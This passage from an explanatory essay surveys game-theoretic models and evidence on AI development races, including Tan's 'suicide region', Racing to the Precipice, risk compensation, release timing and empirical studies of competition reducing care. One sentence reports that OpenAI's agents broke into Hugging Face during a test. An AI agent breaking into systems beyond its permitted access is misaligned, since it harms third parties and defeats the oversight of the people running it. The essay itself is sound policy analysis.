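In the worked example with L = 400, taking part in the race is a bad deal, but a developer that was certain to win would expect 100 − 64 = 36 even with both going fast. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes a stranger case in which firms compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) although reaching it has negative expected value even for the firm that gets there.

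In Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda's model, each firm divides limited resources, such as computing power and researchers, between speed and safety. Resources devoted to speed raise the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while those devoted to safety lower the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe but delay its arrival. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where both researchers work, explained in its account of the paper that each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed as more firms enter. This is plausibly because a firm's safety work helps mainly if that firm reaches AGI first, which is less likely with more competitors.

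For a firm, reaching AGI is worth the expense and the risk of catastrophe only if the number of firms in the race is below a critical level. When there are more, firms cut safety so far that the expected harm outweighs the benefit of winning, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

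The two-developer example reproduces this with L = 650. If both go fast, even a developer that was certain to win would expect 100 − 0.16 × 650 = −4, so it would be better off if the technology were never built. But a developer that believes its rival will go fast expects 50 − 104 = −54 by going fast and 10 − 65 = −55 by being careful, so going fast is slightly less bad. The developers could still avoid this outcome if each trusted the other to be careful, since both being careful is also an equilibrium at L = 650.

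Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that the effect of resources also depends on the critical number. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, it also makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe, because firms can spend more on safety as well as on speed, but if there are more, it makes catastrophe more likely. A limit on computing power could therefore make AI safer in a market with many firms and more dangerous in a market with few.

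Their model helps explain how executives can invest billions in AI while warning about it and asking for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support industry-wide rules because shared limits ease the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company could want such rules purely out of self-interest.

The conclusion about the number of firms is less general than the explanation for why firms race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources fixed when they compare a fragmented market with a concentrated one, but in Gan's model each new company brings its own computing power. If each company's technology carries a fixed amount of danger in that model, adding companies can lead all of them to slow down, though the total danger still rose in the cases Gan calculated.

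### The "suicide region"

In the worked example, a large enough loss ends the race. David Tan, a finance scholar, argues that for AGI it would not. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, has two players, with the United States and China in mind, who are each able to deploy AGI. The one who deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. If V is the value of AGI, p the chance that it is safe, D the loss that each player suffers if it is not, and I the leader's investment, then in a winner-takes-all race:

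- the leader expects p × V − (1 − p) × D − I
- the follower expects −(1 − p) × D

The expected loss, (1 − p) × D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever p × V is greater than I, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

For instance, suppose V is 100, p is 80%, I is 10 and D is 400. The leader expects 80 − 80 − 10 = −10 and the follower expects −80, so a player deploys first even though it expects to lose. If D doubles to 800, the leader expects −90 and the follower −160, so leading is still better by 70.

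Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the suicide region. With these numbers, a player prefers leading to following once AGI is worth more than 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5, but deploying it has a positive expected payoff only once it is worth more than (10 + 80) ÷ 0.8 = 112.5. The suicide region therefore runs from 12.5 to 112.5. Doubling D raises the upper end to 212.5 and leaves the lower end unchanged, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

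The worked example gives a different answer because a developer that slows down there lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 8 or 6 percentage points, and this reduction matters more as the loss grows. Tan assumes that waiting doesn't change the chance of a catastrophe, because the other player will deploy an equally dangerous system. If the worked example made the same assumption, the risk would be 16% whenever the rival went fast, whatever the developer itself did. A careful developer's expected payoff would then be 10 − 0.16 × L, where L is the loss, and a fast developer's would be 50 − 0.16 × L. Going fast would be better by 40 however large the loss was.

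The game in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* falls between the two. The chance of losing control is the same whichever side builds AI, so if the rival is building it, a player faces the same danger whether or not it builds too. The danger then doesn't affect its choice, just as in Tan's analysis. But if the rival is not building AI, a player that goes ahead creates all of the danger and has to weigh it in full, which is why both sides can hold back. Tan's result comes from considering only a rival that will go ahead.

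Tan defends this by saying that the race is already under way, so the other player will accelerate by default. He contrasts his model with a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He says that their analysis applies before a race begins. But two players in the middle of a race can still both stop. Their choice depends on whether each believes the other would carry on regardless, and the fact that a race has started is only partial evidence of that.

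Tan also assumes that AGI becomes safer the longer researchers work on it. If one player waited and this led the other to deploy even a few months later, the chance of a catastrophe would fall, and D would no longer cancel out. His argument explains well why a frightened player may refuse to stop alone, but it leaves open the possibility that a great enough danger could lead both to stop.

The size of the loss, D, also matters if a player thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's, but in that case a larger loss strengthens the case for racing. Suppose a player believes that its AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. Deploying first then cuts the chance of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth 40 when D is 400 and 80 when D is 800. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and finds the reasoning behind it in public statements by Amodei,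 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. The players who fear AGI most then have the strongest reason to hurry, and each may believe itself the safest even though only one can be.

### What the argument depends on

A developer would take such a risk only if speed helped it win and winning were worth a great deal. With L = 400, if a fast developer beat a careful one only 80% of the time, going fast against a careful rival would yield 80 − 40 = 40. Being careful too would yield 42, so the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game. Below 74%, caution would be best whatever the rival did. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that firms may even delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments.

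This explanation also assumes that safety work slows developers down. If careful developers finished just as soon, nobody would gain by cutting corners and the race would do no harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition will encourage a good deal of safety work against many kinds of accident, but that companies neglect research into possible catastrophes. It cites a growing number of reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. The assumption is therefore doubtful for everyday failures, which annoy customers, and more plausible for rare disasters.

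Developers will race at an expected loss only if they also suffer from catastrophes that others cause. Suppose that only the developer at fault suffered, and that two developers going at the same speed each caused half of the risk. With L = 400, both would still go fast, but each would expect 50 − 0.08 × 400 = 18, and a developer that expected a loss could quit and get 0. With L = 600, a fast developer facing a fast rival would expect 50 − 0.08 × 600 = 2, while a careful one would cause only 1 percentage point of the risk and expect 10 − 0.01 × 600 = 4. Both would be careful without needing to trust each other. For a catastrophe on the scale that AI companies warn about, though, it seems safe to assume that everyone would suffer.

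People who favour racing usually assume that the rival's choice is fixed, which is more open to dispute. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the case for racing has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, but objects that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If each developer's choice reliably led the other to do the same, the real alternatives at L = 400 would be 42 if both were careful and −14 if both raced, so both would be careful. Influence that strong would need a binding agreement or something close to it. Weaker influence can work in either direction. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, they may speed up instead if the prize is small compared with what every surviving company would keep anyway.

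The developers must also be roughly right about the danger, because a developer that thinks the risk is 1% when it is really 16% is overconfident and isn't taking a risk that it thinks is too high.

Finally, the example assumes that developers gain nothing when everybody goes faster, since the prize is worth 100 whenever it arrives. But many people in the industry want powerful AI soon for its own sake. If having it early were worth an extra 60 to each developer when both raced, each would expect 46 from both racing, more than the 42 from both being careful. When both players prefer mutual racing to mutual caution, game theorists call the game a deadlock. Developers in a deadlock would race just as hard, but they would not want anyone to stop them. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggested that someone in charge might feel this way because superhuman AI, if it arrives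 quickly, could save them from dying of old age.

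## What makes a race more or less dangerous?

In the two-developer example, the developers were tempted to move fast because speed raised their chance of winning by 40 percentage points. Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the 2019 Lawfare article, calls this kind of effect competitive pressure. He defines it as how much an actor's chance of winning rises with a little more effort spent on winning, if its rivals' effort stays the same.

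In a lottery where everyone holds one ticket, trying harder doesn't improve anyone's chance of winning. Extra effort also barely changes the chances of a developer that is too far ahead to lose or too far behind to win. It matters most when rivals are level and effort reliably improves performance, because a little more effort can then decide the result.

The formula that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, use for contests between two states makes this exact. If d is a competitor's lead in performance (negative if it is behind), its chance of winning is

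p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d))

where exp is the exponential function and m is the "decisiveness" of the race, meaning how strongly a lead in performance translates into victory. The slope of this curve is m × p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. Suppose m is 4. A competitor that is level with its rival then gains about 1 percentage point from an extra 0.01 of performance. A competitor that already has a 99% chance of winning gains only 0.04 points from the same push, and so does one whose chance is 1%.

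The temptation to cut corners is roughly this slope multiplied by what winning is worth. Dafoe expects that as the pressure grows, some competitors will drop out because they can't keep up, and the rest will spend more on winning and less on everything else they value.

### How the size of a lead determines safety

The best-known model of such a race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), describes several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so complete safety lowers the score by one point. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

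A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's safe win. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be high even between teams on good terms, since each may have a lot to lose by coming second.

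Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by g. Once the leader has chosen its safety level s, the other team has two options:

- If it lets the leader win, it expects s × (1 − e).
- If it wants to overtake, it must cut its own safety until its score passes the leader's. That means going just below s − g, so it expects slightly less than s − g.

Letting the leader win is at least as good when s × (1 − e) ≥ s − g, which simplifies to s ≤ g ÷ e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses s = g ÷ e, or s = 1 if g ÷ e is above 1.

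For example, with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The laggard then expects a payoff of 0.2 whether it overtakes or not. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the laggard would overtake, because it would expect 0.3 from doing so and only 0.24 from holding back. With the same lead but enmity of 0.2, the formula gives 1.5, which is capped at 1, so the leader takes every precaution and no disaster happens. The laggard has no reason to overtake, because it expects 0.8 if the safe leader wins and at most 0.7 from overtaking.

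A narrower lead reduces safety, just as greater enmity does. With enmity at 0.6 and a lead of only 0.03, the leader's safety is 0.05 and disaster is 95% likely. If the rivals are level, safety falls to zero. This extreme result comes from the assumption that the highest score always wins. Under that assumption, the smallest advantage over a level rival turns a loss into a certain win.

Each team's capability falls somewhere between zero and a maximum. If the maximum is high, talent and resources usually decide the race and cutting corners gains little, so the danger is lower. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much to change the maximum, because it depends largely on the technology, though they suggest steering research towards methods that don't reward risk-taking.

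### What rivals know about each other

In the same model, the chance of disaster depends on how much the teams know. The table shows this chance for two teams, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

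Complete ignorance is the safest condition. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this was close to the actual situation, since organisations knew their own resources but had no idea how hard AI would be to build.

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, because it fears that its rival is stronger. A strong team has less need to take risks, so a careless winner is likely only when both teams are weak. When both capabilities are known, even two strong teams will take risks if they are close in capability. If capabilities vary widely, two teams are more often close together than both weak, so learning about each other makes disaster more likely. If the range is narrow and enmity is low, learning about each other can make disaster less likely, as in the bottom row.

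Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the warning about knowing rivals' capabilities depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. They added luck using the formula with m, in which a higher m makes a lead more decisive. The 2013 model is the special case in which m is infinite. In their simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, knowing a rival's capability makes disaster more likely only when m is above about 6. Below that, it makes disaster less likely. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%.

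Luck changes the behaviour of close rivals most. Two competitors who know they are evenly matched cut safety because a tiny gain in performance will probably win the race. As luck plays a larger part, that gain helps much less, and both quickly become more careful. Competitors who know only their own strength respond more slowly, because the careless ones are weak and were already counting on their rival being weak too.

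Luck also matters in its own right. In most of the cases Emery-Xu and colleagues examined, risk rises with decisiveness, and they see this in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take. It spent heavily on the project and later went ahead with the first test although some physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, which must have raised enmity, so the effects of decisiveness and enmity can't be separated in this example.

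Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the Americans had learned that they had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviets' four. Emery-Xu and colleagues blame secrecy for the American build-up, since a country that thinks it is behind will take risks to catch up. Fear of being behind may explain how the build-up began, but it can't explain why the American force grew to more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, well after the truth was known.

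It is hard to say where AI falls on this scale. Developers can test a rival's model as soon as it is released but can only guess at what the rival has not released, so their knowledge combines the cases in the table. Nobody has measured m for AI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that it is hard to quantify for any technology. A race is more decisive if more computing power reliably produces a better model than if progress depends on an unpredictable discovery. So it is unclear whether publishing more about capabilities would ease the competition or intensify it. This uncertainty doesn't extend to checking whether a rival is keeping a promise to slow down, because competitors in these models can't make promises.

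The original model also counts only the winner's precautions, which makes it a poor fit for AI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a developer that is behind in the race could have a similar accident. When Emery-Xu and colleagues changed the model so that the loser's carelessness also added to the danger, risk increased, because each competitor benefited less from its own precautions and so took fewer.

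### Safety gains spent on speed

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper on races between states, finds that research can make a technology safer without making the race safer. A safer technology is more tempting to use in a hurry, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Economists call this risk compensation.

The two-developer example shows how large the effect can be. When each developer loses 600 in a catastrophe, both being careful is an equilibrium, with a 2% chance of catastrophe. Suppose researchers make fast development less dangerous, so that the chance of catastrophe falls from 10% to 8% if one developer goes fast and from 16% to 12% if both do. A developer that goes fast against a careful rival now expects 90 − 0.08 × 600 = 42, which is more than the 38 it gets by being careful. Going fast is also better against a fast rival, with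 an expected payoff of −22 rather than −38. The safety improvement therefore leads both developers to go fast, which raises the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 12%.

The same discovery has no downside if the developers were already racing. With a loss of 400, both go fast before and after, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 16% to 12%. This matches the pattern in the working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which states in its abstract that risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit when competitors are not yet using the riskiest technologies. Fierce rivals are more likely to be using them already, so research that makes those technologies safer is more likely to help.

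Stafford and colleagues give autonomous weapons as an example. Major military powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons because they fear terrible mistakes. A partial improvement in safety might persuade them to go ahead while much of the danger remained. Safety research should still continue, but Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes delay sharing a result until it reduces the danger substantially, or work on making a less powerful version of a technology safer so that states will choose it instead.

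### Laggards who gamble

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the closest race is the most dangerous. Stafford and colleagues reach a different conclusion with a model in which competitors can wait and learn. Two states gain knowledge of a technology step by step, at a pace that depends partly on chance. At each point, a state can wait, use a modest version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. With more knowledge, it can get the same performance with less danger.

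A state that is one step behind and dreads losing will use its crude technology at once if that technology has a reasonable chance of success. If the state caught up, it could achieve the same performance more safely, so the danger would fall. The leader may respond to a desperate laggard by taking more risks too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

A laggard that doesn't mind losing so much, or whose technology is too weak to win, will wait. The danger rises if it catches up and begins to compete. Closing the gap may therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much the laggard minds losing and what it can already build.

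The two models give different results because they make different assumptions about what a competitor gains by waiting when it is level with its rivals. Teams in the 2013 model choose only once, and any care they take directly lowers their chance of winning. States in the later model can hope to be first to a version of the technology that is both powerful and safe, so they have a reason to hold back even when they are level. A close race among AI developers is less worrying if waiting a few months would teach them how to make their systems much safer, and more worrying if they would learn little in that time or permanently fall behind.

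### Releasing early, or letting a rival go first

AI developers also have to decide when to release their systems. Choi and colleagues study this decision in a model with two firms and two periods. Neither firm knows whether its AI is safe. In the first period, each can release its system or hold it back for beta testing, a trial before public release that may reveal a fault. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe when released, and the firm then withdraws it and pays for part of the damage. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half of the market when its rival enters later.

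An invented example can illustrate the effect of competition. Suppose two firms compete in a market where safe systems are worth 100 in total each period and an unsafe system costs the firms 450 in liability. Each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and the two are so similar that both are safe or both are unsafe. Testing finds every fault. Releasing an untested system brings in 80 on average and costs 90 in liability on average, for an expected loss of 10. If both firms test first, each expects to earn half of 80, or 40, and there is no catastrophe.

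Now suppose the first firm to release keeps 70% of the market. If its rival is testing, a firm that releases early loses 10 in the first period and expects 56 in the second, for a total of 46, which is more than the 40 it would expect if both tested. If its rival releases early, a firm expects 24 from testing and 35 from also releasing early. Both firms therefore release untested systems and expect 35 instead of 40, with a 20% chance of a catastrophe that testing would have prevented. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, and with these numbers it is a prisoner's dilemma.

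If the first firm keeps only 60%, releasing early against a patient rival yields 38, so neither firm wants to rush first. But a firm whose rival has released early expects 32 from testing and 35 from following, so each firm will do what it expects the other to do. At 55%, both firms test regardless of what they expect. The 60% case is an assurance game, which Choi and colleagues describe as a race driven by fear of missing out. They find that including races of this kind greatly widens the range of conditions under which firms may rush.

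Similar technology can make developers more likely to rush. If two firms build their systems the same way, then when one system is safe, the other probably is too. The firms are therefore more likely to compete for customers, which makes an early hold on the market more valuable. In the example, if the first mover gets 65% of the market, releasing early against a patient rival is worthwhile if the two systems share every fault, but not if their faults are independent.

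Similarity between systems can also make firms wait too long to release them. If tests miss most faults, the best way for a firm to learn whether its system is safe is to watch what happens when its rival releases a similar one. Each firm would therefore like the other to go first. Sometimes only one releases early, or neither does, even though they would earn more together if both did. In the model, as the chance of a fault rises, the typical problem changes from rushing to waiting, and eventually the risk is so high that no firm would release early, with or without competition.

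This waiting is a failure for the firms, but it may benefit everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that when a catastrophe would do great harm to society and the two periods matter about equally, society does best if neither firm releases in the first period. They also assume that a firm can withdraw a dangerous system after one period and limit the damage. If nobody could undo the catastrophe, learning from a rival's mistakes would be far less useful.

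### Is there really a race?

All of this assumes that being first is worth something, which the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) dispute in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Their main target is American talk of a race with China, but much of their argument also applies to companies. They point out that the race to the moon ended when someone landed there, whereas AI development has no finish line, and a country or company that gains the lead can lose it again.

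They also argue that knowledge leaks to competitors, so a leader that speeds up may speed them up too. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked, but the release showed other companies that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies did this, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges.

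Arbel and Tokson doubt that the first company to offer a better model can keep its customers, who often switch based on price and convenience, though they concede that there are strong arguments on both sides. Choi and colleagues expect switching to become harder as AI agents learn their users' habits. They add that users' corrections and requests help the leading company improve its model, but they also note research suggesting that this data may give little advantage where a model soon has all the data it can learn from.

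The absence of a finish line is a good objection to models in which one winner takes everything, such as Armstrong and colleagues'. It is a weaker objection to Choi and colleagues' model, in which the second firm always gets part of the market. In the example above, a first-mover share of 70% was enough to make both firms rush, or 60% if they were nervous. The size of the advantage is therefore what matters, and the evidence on it from 2026 is mixed.

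Leads have become short. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on Epoch AI's index of capabilities for about a year after its release in March 2023. As of July 2026, the second-longest lead was o1's, which lasted a little over three months. The Decoder reported from the same research that the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that a typical model held it for about seven weeks. Epoch AI also found that models anyone can download trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in early 2026. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

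These figures support Arbel and Tokson's claim that leads don't last. They also match the conditions under which Dafoe's slope is steepest. If a new leader emerges every seven weeks, a developer that spends two extra months on testing may release a model that is already second-best. Short leads therefore make winning less valuable, but they also increase how much a little extra speed helps a developer win. The index doesn't show which effect is larger because it measures capability rather than sales, and a company might keep many of the customers it won during a few weeks in front.

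A lasting lead is more plausible if AI greatly speeds up AI research. Choi and colleagues call this an intelligence feedback loop, in which a laboratory with better internal models develops its next models faster and draws further ahead. Arbel and Tokson answer that the advantage would last only if each improvement made the next one come faster. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of chips, factories and electricity to slow the leader until others catch up.

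If such a loop were already moving one company further ahead of the rest, leads at the top of the index should have been growing, but by July 2026 they had not. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI found that the gap between closed and downloadable models had widened slightly since October 2025, but larger budgets could also explain that. Neither comparison rules out the loop. The index covers only released models, while the loop would begin with models that companies keep for themselves. If all the leading laboratories use AI in their research, they may also all speed up without any of them pulling ahead, which would reduce the time for safety work without giving any of them a safer lead.

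Developers' decisions depend on what they believe they could win. A company that sees even a modest chance of a permanent lead has reason to hurry, whether or not such a lead is possible. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race can create one. The earlier project to build an atomic bomb owed much to fear of a German bomb. Albert Einstein, quoted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, said he would have done "nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

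### Factors and their effects

The table lists the main influences on the danger of a race. Each direction holds under the assumptions of the model named beside it.

| Factor | Effect on risk | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals mind losing more (higher enmity) | Raises it, or leaves it unchanged | Armstrong and colleagues; Emery-Xu and colleagues; Stafford and colleagues |
| A narrower lead, known to both sides | Raises it when cutting corners is the only way to get ahead | Armstrong and colleagues |
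| A capable laggard catches up | Lowers it if enmity is high; can raise it if enmity is moderate | Stafford and colleagues |
| Capability counts for more than cutting corners | Lowers it | Armstrong and colleagues |
| Small advantages decide the race more reliably | Usually raises it | Emery-Xu and colleagues |
| Rivals learn each other's capabilities | Raises it in very decisive races, lowers it in less decisive ones | Emery-Xu and colleagues |
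| The loser's systems are dangerous too | Raises it | Emery-Xu and colleagues |
| The riskiest technology becomes somewhat safer | Lowers it if rivals already use that technology; can raise it if they don't | Stafford and colleagues |
| A larger first-mover advantage | Makes early release more likely | Choi and colleagues |
| More similar technologies | Encourages rushing when tests are good, and waiting for a rival when they are poor | Choi and colleagues |

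## Do people and firms become less careful when they compete?

The race models show how competition could make people careless, but not whether it does. To find out, researchers have paid volunteers to play a simplified AI race and studied scientists, garages and airlines under different amounts of pressure.

### A simulated race in which developers copy success

The volunteers' game grew out of a computer simulation in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which a population of developers race in pairs. In each round, a developer makes either a safe move or an unsafe one. Unsafe moves are s times as fast, but they raise the chance of a personal disaster that wipes out the developer's earnings. Some developers always play safe, some never do, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Developers tend to switch to the strategy of whoever has earned more,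 rather than work out which is best.

Suppose the race is short, so that the final prize matters far more than anything earned along the way, and that a developer who never plays safe meets with disaster with probability p. Two results follow:

- Two safe developers get half the prize each. Two unsafe developers also get half each, but s times as fast, and they keep it with probability 1 − p. All developers therefore do better if everyone is safe, provided that s × (1 − p) is less than 1.
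- Safe play spreads only under a stricter condition. If the two types are equally common, a safe developer gets half the prize against its own type and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets half against its own type and the whole prize against a safe one, which is three times as much in total. Safe play earns more only if 3 × s × (1 − p) is less than 1.

If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, everyone does better if all develop safely when p is above 33%, but safe development prevails only when p is above 78%. Between those values, developers end up unsafe and worse off for it. Below 33%, speed benefits the developers, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation could do more harm than good. They also find that in a very long race, developers are sometimes more cautious than is good for them.

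Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found that unsafe play becomes much rarer when a few developers have many rivals and the rest have few. This gives little reason to expect the leading AI companies to be careful, because nearly all of them compete with one another.

### The same race with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned the simulation into a game for people they recruited online. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, each playing a company in a race against one other company. A safe move took a player forward 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone further when it ended won 100 points, worth £2. Unsafe moves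 also earned a little more than safe ones in every round.

Only the winner could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

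The table shows the points a player could expect to earn by always making the same kind of move in a race of average length. The last column shows how often participants played unsafe after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
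| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

With a maximum of 10%, two players do slightly better if both are unsafe, so the game is a deadlock. With a maximum of 60% or 90%, it is an assurance game, in which each player does best by matching the other.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting any data. They expected players to take more care at 90% than at 60%, as the earlier simulation would suggest, and they expected a player's taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, did play unsafe more often, but the groups took part at different times and differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.

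One reason for the lack of difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90% may be that an occasional unsafe move added little risk in either case. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe move in nine rounds is enough to win the whole prize. That move carries a risk of about 7% when the maximum is 60% and 10% when the maximum is 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other patterns, and the strongest was imitation. Players were more likely to make an unsafe move if their rival had just made one. The odds were about 1.8 times as high (a coefficient of about 0.6), so a player who would otherwise make an unsafe move half the time would do so about 65% of the time. The effect was smaller in the statistical model that the researchers had registered in advance, which gives each pair of players its own baseline. In that model, the odds were 1.3 times as high (a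 coefficient of 0.28), and the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, being ahead seems to have made another one slightly more likely. The comparison is also hard to interpret because players can get ahead in this game only by playing unsafe more often than their rival, so the players in front include those most inclined to take risks.

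Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have played without one. Some may have chosen unsafe moves only because they paid better in each round. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this limitation and the fact that the risk fell only on the player who took it. In Gan's model, by contrast, developers race so hard partly because most of the danger they create falls on others. A game that spread the harm might therefore produce more unsafe play. The findings on imitation and falling behind came from a search through the data, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

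An earlier laboratory game, run by Tiokhin and Derex in 2019, did include people without rivals. Hill and Stein, two economists who study competition in science, mention it in the paper discussed below. Players gathered evidence before guessing at a hidden fact. Those with a competitor who could answer first guessed on less evidence and were wrong more often. This better supports the claim that competition itself reduces care, although players who guessed wrong lost only a reward.

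### Biologists racing to publish

Scientists compete to be first with a discovery, and in structural biology we can measure how carefully they worked. Researchers in this field determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. It scores each structure on how precise it is and how well it fits the experimental data, and researchers can't manipulate the scores.

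Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, analysed 20,434 newly solved protein structures. They predicted how often other scientists would cite each one, using only facts that researchers knew before they started, such as which organism the protein came from. They compared promising proteins, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th. The promising proteins were about 60% more likely to have two teams working on them at once. Researchers finished their structures more than two months sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The same pattern in quality appeared within the work of individual scientists, so careless people choosing popular projects does not fully explain it.

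Important proteins may be harder to solve, which could also explain the lower quality. But adjusting for protein size reduced the effect on quality by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups whose mission is to map as many proteins as possible, and which publish papers on only about a fifth of the structures they solve. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should have fallen just as steeply for these groups, but it fell much less. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition, which by this estimate shortened work on promising proteins by about four months and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations. The comparison is imperfect because the mapping groups tend to work on simpler proteins.

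To get closer to a true experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told a randomly chosen group that a rival team was probably working on the same thing, and told the rest that this was unlikely. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, while the others said 17. But they scored only 3.4% lower on a list of precautions, such as repeating key experiments. More than 8,000 researchers in other sciences gave broadly similar answers. If they answered honestly, scientists get most of the extra speed without skipping whole steps. But they may have been reluctant to admit to cutting corners, and someone can complete every step on a list but rush the work.

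Scientists race to publish first even when the prize for winning isn't huge. Hill and Stein's earlier paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), found that teams who lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work, although the winners got more attention. This weakens the argument that AI companies have little reason to hurry because no company can win the whole market.

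Later researchers made up most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The harm from competition in this field was mostly waste, because the mistakes could be corrected. The same haste would be much more serious with a technology whose first failure did lasting damage.

### When customers want less care

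In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. A garage that fails a car may lose the owner's repair business, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year, while the extra pollution from passing it falls on everyone. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars.

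Differences between the cars are unlikely to explain this. The effect was strongest for cars whose tests were easiest to fake, and it appeared only where neighbouring garages could take customers away. Garages with more rivals were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. New garages were the most lenient, which suggests newcomers led the decline in standards and established garages followed.

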